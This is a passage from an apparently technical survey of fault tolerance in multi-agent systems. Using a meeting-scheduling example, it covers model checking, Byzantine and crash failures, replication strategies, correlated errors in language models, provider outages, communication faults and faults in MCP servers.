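However, the search is exhaustive only within the model. The modelled channel can deliver messages in both directions, in one direction or in neither. It can't delay a message, duplicate it or change a 0 into a 1, so the results don't show what the protocol would do in those cases. The compiler injected one fault into one variable, and Ezekiel and Lomuscio left multiple faults and faults in the agents' rules of action to future work. Similarly, if a model of the scheduler gave participants no way to withdraw, the checker would never reach the state that Ben's assistant was in, and it could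 report the negotiation as correct.

The other constraint is the size of the system. The sender, the receiver and the channel have four states each, which gives at most 64 combinations before the compiler adds the injector. Model checkers can handle far more by treating many states together, but Winikoff and Cranefield wrote five years later that the technique was still limited to quite small systems when applied to agent implementations. An engineer with a larger system has to simplify it first, and may leave out a detail that matters.

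### When the messages are free text

The sender in the protocol can only send a 0, a 1 or nothing, but an agent built on a language model can send any text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word messages. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. An agent's response to a message may also depend on earlier messages.

Testers of ordinary programs handle large input spaces by grouping inputs. They test one offer and one refusal, assuming that the program treats all offers alike and all refusals alike. This is less reliable with free text. A language model may respond differently to two messages that mean the same thing, so a successful test of one wording is limited evidence about another. Some messages also fit neither group, such as a reply from Ben's assistant that Tuesday at ten is fine unless the rail strike goes ahead. The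 initiator's agent might record this as a yes and omit the condition.

Free text also lets the newer agents handle some situations that their designers did not foresee. Ben's assistant could write that he can no longer come, and the initiator's agent would probably interpret this correctly, although nobody had defined a message for withdrawing. The older scheduler could not have done this. But interpreting the message correctly doesn't settle what should happen to the meeting, and the model will choose an outcome, perhaps a different one each time.

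The outcome of that choice depends on how well the model handles situations unlike those in its training and testing. In a report on the risks of multi-agent systems, Gradient Institute lists "brittle generalisation" among the sources of failures that cascade through a network of agents. It also warns that agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs. If so, asking a second agent to check how the first interpreted an odd message may add little protection when both run on the same model.

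Fault injection can be used to study this without listing every message. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) presents a framework for injecting 15 types of fault into systems of language-model agents, covering errors in an agent's own reasoning and in the coordination between agents. It argues that the usual evaluations record only whether the whole task succeeded, which reveals little about how a failure arose or how well the agents recovered. The approach resembles Ezekiel and Lomuscio's fault injector, but with MAS-FIRE the engineer observes particular runs, which are not guaranteed to cover every state. People also chose the 15 types in advance, so good recovery from those faults is encouraging but only indirect evidence of how the agents would handle a situation nobody thought to list.

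Winikoff and Cranefield reached a similar conclusion about BDI agents, comparing them to pilots and surgeons, whom we examine and certify without any assurance that they will act well in every situation. For dangerous work, they advised building precautions into the surrounding system, such as a process that double-checks information or a backup that acts as a co-pilot. A modest version for Ben's assistant would be to stop and ask Ben whenever it receives a message it has no rule for.

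This precaution is easier to build into the older kind of agent, which accepts a fixed set of messages and can detect one that matches none of its rules. A language model usually produces a plausible reply to whatever it receives, and *MAS-FIRE* describes misread instructions and similar errors as spreading without raising the runtime exceptions that would alert the surrounding code. The assistant may therefore keep negotiating as usual in a state that nobody foresaw.

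## Processor faults

A processor fault is a failure in the machine or process that runs an agent, so it can stop an agent whose code and design are both sound. Rewriting the agent's rules won't repair a failed machine, but a copy of the agent on another machine can continue its work. Program bugs and missing rules are part of the agent itself, so a copy would have them too.

### How a host can fail

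Guessoum and colleagues use a common classification with four kinds of failure, which differ in what the rest of the system observes:

- In a crash failure, the component stops producing output. Ines's assistant calls for proposals, collects the offers and is never heard from again.
- An omission failure is a temporary crash. The assistant misses some messages and then resumes.
- In a timing failure, the output comes outside its permitted time. The acceptance reaches Ben's assistant an hour after it has given the slot to somebody else.
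- In an arbitrary or Byzantine failure, the component may produce any output at any time. The assistant might tell Ben's agent that the meeting is on Tuesday and Carla's that it is on Wednesday.

A crashed host, a slow host and a lost message are hard to tell apart from outside because in each case no message arrives, so systems act on the suspicion that a host has crashed. *DARX*, by Marin, Bertier and Sens, describes a framework for copying agents in which servers regularly send each other short messages called heartbeats. If a server's heartbeats stop, the others treat it as crashed and use copies of its agents on other hosts. The suspicion may be wrong, so DARX can allow more time for heartbeats from distant groups of machines than from nearby ones.

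Heartbeats don't help against a Byzantine failure, because the faulty host may go on sending them. The other agents have to compare the messages they have received. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that if up to *f* agents may be faulty and messages are unsigned, the sound agents can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 agents in total. Tolerating one faulty agent therefore requires at least four agents.

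Three agents are too few to tolerate even one fault. Suppose Ben's assistant hears "Tuesday" from Ines's, while Carla's reports having heard "Wednesday". Either Ines's assistant told them different things or Carla's is misreporting. If Carla's is at fault, Ben's must choose Tuesday, because Ines's assistant is the initiator and is sound. Ben's assistant can't distinguish the two cases, so it must choose Tuesday in both. By the same reasoning, Carla's assistant chooses Wednesday when Ines's is at fault, so the two sound agents disagree.

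With a fourth agent, each of the three receivers can compare the day it heard from the initiator with the days the other two receivers report, and take the majority. If the initiator is faulty, all three receivers compare the same three values and reach the same result. If one receiver is faulty, each of the others still has two true values and one false one. Signatures remove the limit, because Carla's assistant could then prove what Ines's assistant had sent.

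Tolerating crashes takes far fewer agents. A service needs only *f* + 1 copies to survive *f* crashes, since the remaining copy can do the work. This is a large part of the appeal of assuming that hosts fail silently, as Guessoum and colleagues and Marin and colleagues both do.

### The arithmetic of many agents and many copies

Suppose a system needs all 100 of its agents, and each agent is up 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. The probability that all of them are up at a given moment is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At least one agent is therefore down almost two thirds of the time, even though each is down for less than four days a year.

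Copies have the opposite effect, because the service stops only when every copy is down at the same time. If three independent replicas are each up 90% of the time, all three are down 0.1³ of the time, so at least one is up 99.9% of the time. Giving each of the 100 agents one equally reliable copy would reduce each agent's downtime to 0.01², and all 100 agents would be available 0.9999¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 99%. This assumes that the copy takes over immediately.

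Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if one failure does not make another more likely. Suppose the three replicas also share a power supply that is down 1% of the time. The service is then up only 0.99 × 0.999 of the time, or about 98.9%, with eleven times as much downtime as before. Adding more replicas cannot raise the figure above 99%. Cooper includes the assumption of independence in the definition of a "troupe", which is a set of replicas on machines with independent failure modes.

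Dependence can also help. If all 100 agents run on one machine that is up 99% of the time, and nothing else fails, they are all up at the same time 99% of the time. Spreading agents over many machines makes sense when the system can work without some of its agents, or when each agent has a copy on another machine.

### Active and passive replication

In active replication, every copy works all the time:

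1. The system delivers each incoming message to all the replicas, in the same order.
2. Every replica processes the message and updates its own state.
3. The system passes on one reply and discards the duplicates.
4. If a replica crashes, the others continue without a break.

With *n* replicas, the system does the same work *n* times. In passive replication, only one copy works while the others stand by:

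1. One replica, the primary, processes all the messages.
2. At intervals it saves its state and sends it to the standbys.
3. If the primary fails, the remaining replicas elect a successor.
4. The successor restarts from the last saved state.

Passive replication uses less processor time than active replication, but saving and sending the state also takes substantial resources, and recovery is slower. Briot and colleagues recommend active replication where failures are frequent or deadlines are strict, and passive replication otherwise.

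Active replication also requires that an agent's starting state and the messages it receives fully determine its behaviour, so that replicas stay identical. Agents often don't meet this requirement because, as Marin and colleagues point out, they may act on their own initiative and change state unpredictably. DARX therefore offers a semi-active version, in which a leader forwards its messages to followers. When messages don't fully determine the agent's behaviour, the leader must also send its changes of state. An agent built on a language model seems to need this, since two copies may answer the same call for proposals with different times.

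Passive replication can repeat an action. Suppose Ines's assistant pays a deposit for a meeting room and crashes before it next saves its state. Its successor finds no record of the payment and pays again. Pleisch and Schiper's *Fault-Tolerant Mobile Agent Execution* explains that replication keeps a single failure from blocking an agent but may make the agent execute more than once, which matters when its operations have side effects. Giving each payment a number would let the bank recognise and ignore the repeat.

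### What Fedoruk and Deters built

A group of replicas is awkward for other agents to deal with, because they would have to know which copy to address and might receive the same answer several times. Fedoruk and Deters put a proxy in front of the group. All messages to, from and within the group go through the proxy. It also manages the replicas' state, so the group looks like a single agent to the other agents.

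They implemented this on FIPA-OS, a platform for running agents that had no built-in replication. According to Guessoum and colleagues, the designer therefore had to set up the replication before the system started. *Using dynamic proxy agent replicate groups to improve fault-tolerance in multi-agent systems* combines the proxy with passive replication to limit the overhead, and concludes from experiments and application tests that the technique is viable. This modest conclusion supports the claim that a group of copies can appear as a single agent, but the gain in availability still depends on how the hosts fail.

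Marin and colleagues accept that a proxy crash needn't be fatal, because the system can generate a new proxy while any replica survives. They still object that the proxy can become congested, since all the group's traffic passes through it. Fedoruk and Deters proposed a hierarchy of proxies to relieve this congestion. They named consistent reading and writing of data, and the locking of shared resources, as further problems to solve.

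### Deciding which agents to copy

Briot and colleagues assume that the scheduler has the resources to duplicate at most 60 of its more than 100 assistants. The best ones to duplicate change as negotiations start and finish, so the system, while running, calculates each agent's criticality from its roles and activity.

The designer sets the role weights by hand, at 0.7 for an initiator and 0.3 for a participant. The system recognises the roles from the messages. An agent that sends a call for proposals, for instance, must be an initiator. Activity combines the agent's share of processor time in some interval with its share of all communication:

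activity = (*d*₁ × processor share + *d*₂ × communication share) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

criticality = (*a*₁ × sum of role weights + *a*₂ × activity) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)

The designer also chooses *d*₁, *d*₂, *a*₁ and *a*₂. If all four are 1, and an assistant has used 20% of the processor time and accounted for 4% of the communication, its activity is 0.12. Its criticality is then (0.7 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.41 as an initiator and 0.21 as a participant. If it is arranging one meeting and taking part in another, its criticality is 0.56.

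A third formula turns criticality into a number of replicas:

replicas = minimum + criticality × budget / total criticality, rounded to a whole number

Briot and colleagues give an example with 24 agents, a budget of 20 replicas and a minimum of zero. The total criticality is 10.6.

| Agents | Criticality of each | Share before rounding | Replicas of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.70 | 2 |
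| 10 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 |

This uses 18 of the 20 replicas, but rounding can give much worse results with other numbers. If 30 agents were equally critical, each share would be 0.67, which rounds up to one, so the formula would require 30 replicas. With 50 such agents, each share would be 0.4, which rounds down to zero, so no agent would get a replica.

In the later chapter, Guessoum and colleagues raised the participant's weight to 0.4 and based the score on roles alone. They also replaced the sum with a different way of combining the weights:

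criticality = (product of the weights)^(2/3) × (1 − product of (1 − each weight))^(1/3)

For an agent with one role, this measure equals the weight of that role, so an initiator scores 0.7. An agent that is both initiator and participant scores 0.28^(2/3) × 0.82^(1/3), or about 0.40. This seems the wrong way round, because an assistant that takes on a second meeting becomes less critical by this measure, although its loss would now disrupt two meetings.

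Another approach used no role weights and estimated how far agents depend on each other from the number of messages between them. In a test with 1,500 agents, a program introduced 1,000 faults in ten minutes by stopping randomly chosen agents. A run failed if the program stopped a critical agent that had no replica. Both approaches did better than copying agents at random, and the one based on messages did best. The test measured how well each approach picks the agents that need protection, but not how well a replica takes over. It also counted negotiations that had ended, whether or not they had produced a meeting.

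Marin and colleagues measured how much time selective copying saves. They used the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in which philosophers at a table alternate between thinking and eating and share chopsticks. Each philosopher was an agent. A thinking philosopher had no copy, a hungry one had a passive standby, and an eating one, which was holding chopsticks that others needed, had a semi-active follower. In tests with two to 50 philosophers on a cluster of computers, finishing 100 meals took close to the time it took without any replication, and generally much less than when every philosopher always had a semi-active follower. With only two philosophers, however, switching between strategies took more time than it saved. Marin and colleagues discarded runs in which a failure occurred, so the comparison covers the time that replication adds but not the speed of recovery.

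### Teams of brokers

Kumar and Cohen, in *Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture*, avoid keeping idle copies. Many agent systems have brokers, which put agents in touch with one another and pass on their requests. A large system has several anyway, so Kumar and Cohen let them cover for each other:

1. When an agent registers with a broker, the broker sends the agent's name and address to its teammates.
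2. If a broker disappears, each teammate tries to contact the agents that had registered with it.
3. An agent accepts the first broker to reach it and refuses the others.
4. The successful broker informs its teammates, which stop trying.

One experiment started with eight brokers and killed them one by one. The system kept working until only one was left, although requests in progress when a broker failed took longer. While no brokers were failing, response times with and without the teamwork code showed no statistically significant difference.

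Marin and colleagues nevertheless describe the overhead of broker teams as tremendous and growing with the size of the system. Kumar and Cohen's result doesn't settle this, since they ran everything on one computer with no network and at most a handful of brokers. Finding no difference at that size is weak evidence about a thousand agents on a hundred machines. Marin and colleagues' other criticism is harder to answer. The scheme reconnects agents whose broker has died, but does nothing for an ordinary agent that has itself crashed. If Ines's assistant crashed, it would still be lost, along with the offers it had collected.

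### When the copies fail together

Identical copies have the same bugs, and with passive replication they can fail one after another. Suppose a badly formed date in one message crashes Ines's assistant. The copy that replaces it starts from the last saved state, receives the same message and crashes too, as does the next one. Heartbeats would show a series of dead processes, which looks like a hardware problem.

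Huhns, Holderfield and Zavala Gutierrez, in *Achieving Software Robustness via Large-Scale Multiagent Systems*, propose using agents that have similar responsibilities but different algorithms. They compare this to strengthening a bridge by adding beams that do the same job as the existing ones but are not identical to them. If two of three programs give the same answer and the third differs, a vote can correct the third. Huhns and colleagues argue that agents suit this approach because they can already negotiate and reconcile different views, so a designer can add another agent without rebuilding the rest.

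Three voting agents can tolerate one fault only if a reliable component counts the votes. Huhns and colleagues want the agents to correct each other without a central controller. If a faulty agent can then send different messages to different agents, tolerating one fault again requires four agents.

In their small trial, they wrapped four sorting programs as agents. Each agent reported whether it could sort the given data and how efficiently, and the most efficient one then did the sorting. The group could sort words and decimal numbers, which most of its members could not. But only one program ran each time, so if a bug had made its answer wrong, there would have been no other result to check it against. The trial supports the claim that varied agents can handle more kinds of input, which is a different benefit from masking bugs.

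N-version programming is the older idea of writing the same program several times. According to Huhns and colleagues, it multiplies the cost of writing and maintaining the software, and every version may repeat the same mistake from the specification. They still expect different algorithms to have errors in different places.

Knight and Leveson (1986) had already tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were good, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases. Some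 inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

Using different versions still helps, because a majority vote removes the errors that only one version makes. But the reliability calculations overstate how reliable software will be, by an amount nobody can work out in advance.

Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different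 providers.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of adding models to a system that votes. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between, and the designer can't assume that buying models from three companies will bring accuracy close to 97.2%.

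### Hosted language models

Most of the calculations above treat each agent's host as separate. But an agent built on a language model usually depends on both the machine that runs its harness and the provider's servers that run the model. A hundred agents may run on a hundred machines and still send every request to the same provider. In that case, copying the harness to more machines protects against machine failures but not against a provider outage, which is the larger risk.

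Each of the four kinds of failure has a counterpart at the provider. An outage stops all replies, like a crash. On 10 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers cut many of them off from the network and disrupted ChatGPT and the company's service for developers for hours. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer may send in a given time, resembles an omission failure and also fits the part of the class that covers resource shortages. It is easier to handle than silence because the provider normally returns an explicit refusal and the harness can wait. When a provider is overloaded, replies may come too late to use.

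Silent errors are the hardest to deal with, because the reply arrives on time and looks normal. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to a processor that got one particular calculation wrong. It computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, and reported no error. The software used the result as the size of a file and so treated the file as empty.

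*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a comparable case with language models, in which three infrastructure faults intermittently made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, affecting 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour. Another was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so a question in English might get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a defect in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. Anthropic's evaluations did not clearly reveal the problem, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes.

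No chip had broken in any of the three cases. By cause, the compiler defect is a program bug and the wrong setting is an operator's mistake. For an agent that used the service, however, both were processor faults of the arbitrary kind, since its own code was unchanged and its host had begun to return wrong output. The agent's developer could not repair either. A second provider would have helped if something in the system had noticed that the first provider's answers had got worse.

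## Communication faults

Agents can end up with inconsistent calendars even when their code and machines work correctly, because each learns about the others only through messages. The fault can be in the transport, when the network mishandles a message or breaks the link. It can also be in the meaning, when a message arrives intact but the sender should not have sent it, or the receiver interprets it differently than the sender intended.

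### Six ways to spoil one negotiation

Suppose Ines's assistant is arranging a meeting with Ben and Carla. Each transport fault does a different kind of damage:

- Loss: the acceptance of Ben's offer disappears. Ines's assistant thinks it has settled Tuesday at ten, but Ben's still treats the hour as a mere offer and may give it to somebody else.
- Delay: Carla's offer arrives after Ines's assistant has stopped collecting offers. The meeting goes ahead without her, although she was free.
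- Duplication: the call for proposals reaches Ben's assistant twice. It takes the second copy for a second meeting and blocks two hours.
- Reordering: Ines's assistant calls for proposals for Tuesday and then sends a correction to Wednesday. Ben's assistant receives the correction first, takes the older call for the latest word and offers a time on Tuesday.
- Corruption: one altered character turns Ben's offer of 10:00 into 16:00, and Ines's assistant accepts an hour that Ben never offered.
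- Partition: the network splits, with a copy of the meeting-room calendar on each side. Both sides book the room for Tuesday at ten, and neither learns of the other's booking until the link returns.

Most agents communicate over TCP, the internet's standard method of reliable delivery. TCP numbers the data, resends missing pieces, discards duplicates and checks for corruption, so within one connection only delay and partition remain common. But if the connection breaks, the sender can't determine whether its last message arrived. If the agent reconnects and resends the message, TCP can't detect the duplicate. TCP's acknowledgements also come from the receiving machine rather than the agent, so an agent may crash before it reads an acknowledged message.

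### The two generals problem

Sending more confirmations doesn't remove the doubt about whether a message arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, a name usually traced to Jim Gray's lecture notes of 1978. Two generals on opposite hills can win only if they attack together, and their messengers have to cross a valley where the enemy may catch them. The first general proposes a time and waits for an answer. The second answers but doesn't know whether the answer arrived, so he doesn't know whether the first will attack. If the first general acknowledges the answer, he doesn't know whether his acknowledgement arrived, so he can't be sure the second will attack.

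A proof by contradiction shows that no finite exchange works. Suppose an exchange with a fixed maximum number of messages always led both generals to the same decision, and led them to attack whenever every messenger got through. The sender of the last message in such a successful run never learns whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it were lost. Since the generals always decide alike, the receiver would then attack too. The exchange would therefore work just as well without that message. The same reasoning eliminates each earlier message in turn, until both generals attack without having received any message, and so without having agreed on a time.

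Two assistants face the same problem if each should buy its owner a train ticket only when it is certain that the other owner will travel too. The task in Ezekiel and Lomuscio's bit protocol is easier because the sender only has to learn that the bit arrived, and the receiver doesn't have to learn whether its acknowledgement arrived.

In practice, designers accept a low probability of disagreement. If the network loses each message independently with a probability of 10%, all five copies of a confirmation will be lost once in 100,000 attempts on average. During a partition the losses aren't independent, so five copies are no better than one. Alternatively, one side can commit first and accept the risk of disagreement. For example, Ben's assistant books the hour as soon as it receives the acceptance, and Ines's resends the acceptance until it receives a confirmation. The calendars will then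 eventually agree if the link recovers, but the delay can't be predicted.

### Dead, slow or cut off

When Ben's assistant stops replying, Ines's assistant can't tell whether it has crashed, is slow or has been cut off, just as with a silent host. A known limit on delay would help. If every message arrived within two seconds and every working agent answered within five, going nine seconds without a reply after sending a message would prove that something had failed, though not what.

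Few real systems have a limit on message delays, least of all when agents wait for language models whose replies take anywhere from seconds to minutes. Without a limit, other agents cannot distinguish a dead agent from one that is about to answer, however long they wait. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if delays have no limit and even one member of a group may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the group will reach a decision, even if no messages are lost.

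Designers choose a timeout and treat an agent as failed when the timeout expires. DARX does this when heartbeats stop, and the platform in *Combining Exception Handling and Replication* does it when an agent leaves messages unanswered.

With a long timeout, every agent waits a long time for one that has crashed. Shortening the timeout increases the risk of treating a slow agent as crashed, and this risk also grows with the size of the group. If each of 20 participants independently answers within the timeout 99% of the time, all 20 do so in only 82% of negotiations. In the other 18%, the initiator wrongly gives up on at least one participant.

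The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the system does next. Asking again adds only one message, but starting a replacement for an assistant that is still running can leave Ben with two assistants, each making promises on his behalf. I would therefore set a short timeout for asking again and a much longer one for starting a replacement.

### Asking again, once

In a multi-agent system, an agent may also receive no reply because the other agent has decided not to answer. In *A New Performative for Handling Lack of Answers of Autonomous Agents*, Potiron, Taillibert and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2009) treat such a decision as a fault from the waiting agent's point of view, and call the general situation of receiving no answer the "empty mailbox problem". They propose a new message type, Resend, that an agent can use without knowing why its mailbox is empty.

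A plain retry sends the original message again. Resend wraps the original in a new message, which tells the other agent that the sender still wants an answer and has seen none. Potiron and colleagues compare it to writing "In a previous mail, I asked you this question" instead of reloading a web page. It works as follows:

1. Ines's assistant sends a call for proposals and waits.
2. When its timeout expires, it sends a Resend containing the call and enters a separate waiting state.
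3. If an answer arrives, it carries on as though nothing had happened.
4. If none arrives, it treats the fault as permanent. It looks for another agent that can do the job, or changes its plan.

Ben's assistant can tell a Resend from a new request, so it need not block a second hour if it has already handled the original. It can reply that it has answered before, which suggests that the answer was lost in transit. If it had chosen to ignore the request, it can reconsider. Different code may also handle the Resend, so resending occasionally avoids a bug that the original message triggered.

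The main drawback of Resend is the extra work for the developer of the receiving agent. A Resend may arrive when the agent has never seen the original message, has already replied, or has moved on to a later stage of the conversation, and each case needs a different response. Potiron and colleagues suggest building Resend into standard protocols once, so that developers only have to fill in the decisions, and a follow-up paper, *Autonomous Agents*, focuses on this integration. The sender also has to wait through a second timeout before it tries anything else.

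Potiron and colleagues allow only one Resend per message. More would look like a defective program repeating itself, and would burden an agent that may be silent because it is overloaded. When many agents repeat themselves at once, the result can be a message storm, a case of unwanted emergent behaviour. In their tests with lost messages, the method succeeded when the fault had passed by the time the Resend arrived. If Ben's assistant is still overloaded when the Resend arrives, it ignores that too. The method is sensible, but like everything else here it depends on a well-chosen timeout, and Potiron and colleagues leave that choice open.

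### Acting without the missing information

Sometimes an agent never receives the information it needs and has to act anyway. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, looked for a general rule for acting in this situation and mostly found that there isn't one.

The model is a game. Each agent chooses an action, and its payoff depends on its own action and everybody else's. A separate number between 0 and 1, the welfare, measures how good the joint result is for the system. The agents take turns at random, and on its turn an agent switches to the action with the highest payoff given what the others are currently doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by switching alone. The designer chooses the payoffs in advance so that the agents will settle in an equilibrium with high welfare.

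Suppose agent 1 can no longer observe agent 2's action. It still knows its own payoff for each action agent 2 might be taking, but it has to combine these payoffs into a single estimate. It could use the lowest, highest, average or sum. Brown and colleagues allow any rule that gives equal estimates for equal sets of payoffs, and a higher estimate to one set than another if, when both are sorted by size, the first has the higher payoff at every position.

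An invented example shows how all such rules can mislead. Ines's assistant has to choose a day and can't see which day Ben's has chosen:

| Ines's choice | Payoff if Ben chose Tuesday | Payoff if Ben chose Wednesday | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Wednesday | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |

If Ben's assistant has chosen Tuesday, Ines's should too, but Wednesday has the higher estimate under every permitted rule. In a three-agent game that Brown and colleagues constructed, a misjudgement of this sort by one agent leads all three into an equilibrium with a total payoff of 5δ instead of 3 − δ, where δ can be arbitrarily small. With δ = 0.01, the total falls from 2.99 to 0.05.

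In both examples, the hidden agent matters a great deal to the agent that has lost sight of it. One might hope that losing sight of an unimportant agent would do little harm. Brown and colleagues call agent 2 "ε-inconsequential" to agent 1 if nothing agent 2 does can change agent 1's payoff by more than ε. They also studied potential games, a well-behaved class in which, when an agent switches actions, the welfare changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff.

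Even then, for every ε above zero, they could construct a game in which the best result the agents can settle on after the failure has at most a fraction ε of the welfare of the worst result they could settle on before it. No permitted rule prevents this, even if agent 1 picks the rule after seeing the whole game. Letting the agents explore by occasionally choosing inferior actions doesn't prevent it either.

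The damage builds up over many steps. If agent 1's estimates stay between the lowest and highest possible payoffs, a mistaken switch in a potential game lowers the welfare by at most 2ε, so welfare can't fall far in a small game. Brown and colleagues proved that when agents explore in this way, a potential game with fewer than *k* combinations of actions keeps at least 1 − 8ε(*k* − 1) of its best welfare. With ε = 0.001, three agents with two actions each have eight combinations and keep at least 93.6%. Ten such agents have 1,024 combinations, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

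They also found a condition under which the failure does no lasting harm in a potential game with at least three agents and a single equilibrium. For any given actions of the agents that agent 1 can still see, its estimates must favour only actions that would maximise the welfare if agent 2 then made the best possible choice. The original equilibrium then remains the only one. Agent 1 usually can't tell whether its estimates meet this condition, because it knows its own payoffs but not the welfare.

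In a system of exploring agents that all share one payoff function, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if only agent 1 can no longer observe agent 2, even when agent 2 is inconsequential. If none of the other agents can observe agent 2 either, and all of them use the highest possible payoff as their estimate, the system keeps at least 1 − ε of its best welfare. Brown and colleagues remark that it might therefore be better to cut off an unreliable agent from all the others than to leave it partly connected, but they do not recommend it.

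These are constructed worst cases, and they don't show how often real systems come close to them. They also assume that agents remember nothing of earlier rounds. But they do show that no fallback rule is safe in every system, so a designer has to look at the particular task. *Planning Not to Talk* (2022) presents a way to choose, in advance, a joint plan for cooperating agents that still works when communication fails.

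### Messages that arrive intact

In the faults of meaning, the network has done its job. Poutakidis, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *An exploration of bugs and debugging in multi-agent systems*, collected bugs from systems that students had built for a class on agents. A later chapter, Poutakidis, Winikoff and colleagues (2009), in *Debugging and Testing of Multi-Agent Systems using Design Artefacts*, defines four types that involve messages:

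- The agent sends the wrong message, such as a refusal after it has already agreed.
- It fails to send a message that the protocol requires.
- It sends a message to the wrong recipient, so that Carla's assistant receives the acceptance meant for Ben's.
- It sends the same message several times when once was enough.

In 2014, Winikoff summarised the earlier paper and pointed out that its types describe failures in message behaviour, not the underlying faults, and that the paper doesn't report how often each type occurred.

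Poutakidis and colleagues call departures from the protocol bugs because the designers had specified who may send which message, and when. Such a departure is a difference between program and design, and so counts as a program bug under the five-class list. To detect these departures, their debugging tool receives a copy of every message and follows each conversation through a diagram of the protocol. It reports an error if a message doesn't lead from the current stage to a permitted next one, or comes from an agent in the wrong role.

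When a message is missing, the tool only gives a warning, since the developer may have set the timer too short, and it removes the warning if the message turns up. The tool copies each message when an agent sends it, not when the other agent receives it. If the network lost the acceptance on its way to Ben's assistant, the tool would record it as sent and later warn that the confirmation was overdue. The developer might then search the code of Ben's assistant for a bug, even though the network caused the problem.

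Program bugs and communication faults can both produce repeated messages, but they need different treatment. BDI agents try another plan when one fails. If the first plan sends an order to a shop and then fails at a later step, the second may send the order again, and the shop may deliver twice. The cause is a program bug, but to the shop it looks as if the network has duplicated a message. Numbering each message would deal with the network's duplicates, but the second plan creates a new message with a new number. The shop would have to recognise the repeated order, or the programmer would have to correct the plans.

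A protocol monitor of this kind would not detect that two agents had interpreted the same words differently. Suppose Ben's assistant in Berlin offers "Tuesday, 10:00" to Ines's in London, and the protocol doesn't say whose time zone applies. Both assistants send the right messages in the right order, but Ben and Ines turn up an hour apart. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes a similar weakness in A2A, a current protocol for communication between agents. A2A messages have "parts" and "metadata" fields, but the protocol leaves their use so open that agents may interpret them differently. This can happen even if neither agent has a bug, because the gap is in the specification they share. I would put it closer to unforeseen states than to communication faults, even though it shows up only in communication.

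### Faults in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents built on language models reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data and prompt templates, and the agent's software requests them with messages in a fixed format. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) studied faults that occur while these servers run. They started from 473 actively maintained projects on GitHub, confirmed 833 discussions of runtime faults by hand, and sorted them into 11 categories with 27 subcategories.

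The categories include protocol interactions, tool calls, the enforcement of message formats, stored state, timeouts and cancellations. Much of this concerns the meaning of messages more than their transport. For example, a server may accept a setting but not apply it, so the tool does something other than what the agent asked. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that a server can start normally and keep running while delivering incorrect service. An agent that checks only whether the server responds would miss this fault.

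Transport faults also occur without a network. An MCP server on the same machine often sends its replies through standard output, which programs also use to print text, so a stray log line can corrupt the stream of messages. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) recommend that developers keep logs separate. Of 3,282 bug reports from projects that provide MCP servers, they identified 407, or about one in eight, as related to MCP.

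Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers, who had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories of fault. This is good evidence that the faults are familiar, but the developers came from the same projects as the bug reports, and having encountered a fault once is little evidence of how often it occurs. The study also leaves out faults confined to the agents, the software that coordinates them or the deployment infrastructure. It would therefore exclude cases where a model misreads a correct reply from a tool, as well as most broken links.

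## Unwanted emergent behaviour

A multi-agent system can cause harm even when no part is broken, every message arrives and every agent interprets it correctly. In the scheduler example, each assistant moved meetings to make room for more important ones, as its owner wanted, but the resulting wave of rescheduling still disrupted the office's morning.

Wagner defines a problem as emergent if the programs and designs are sound, no rights are violated, and the combined effect is harmful and unintended. Rights depend on the rules of the system, and Wagner discusses two principles that economists know from human societies. Under the exclusion principle, each agent has its own domain, which encryption or similar barriers can protect. Under the contract principle, agents choose their partners freely and keep their agreements. The wave of rescheduling can fit this definition if the assistants move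 meetings only with the participants' consent. If they drop confirmed meetings, they break agreements, and somebody is to blame for the harm.

### Weak and strong emergence

Some properties of a system follow directly from its parts, as the weight of an aeroplane does. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, calls systems with such properties resultant. An emergent property differs in kind from the properties of the parts and requires different terms to describe. For example, a gas has a temperature, but its atoms have only velocities.

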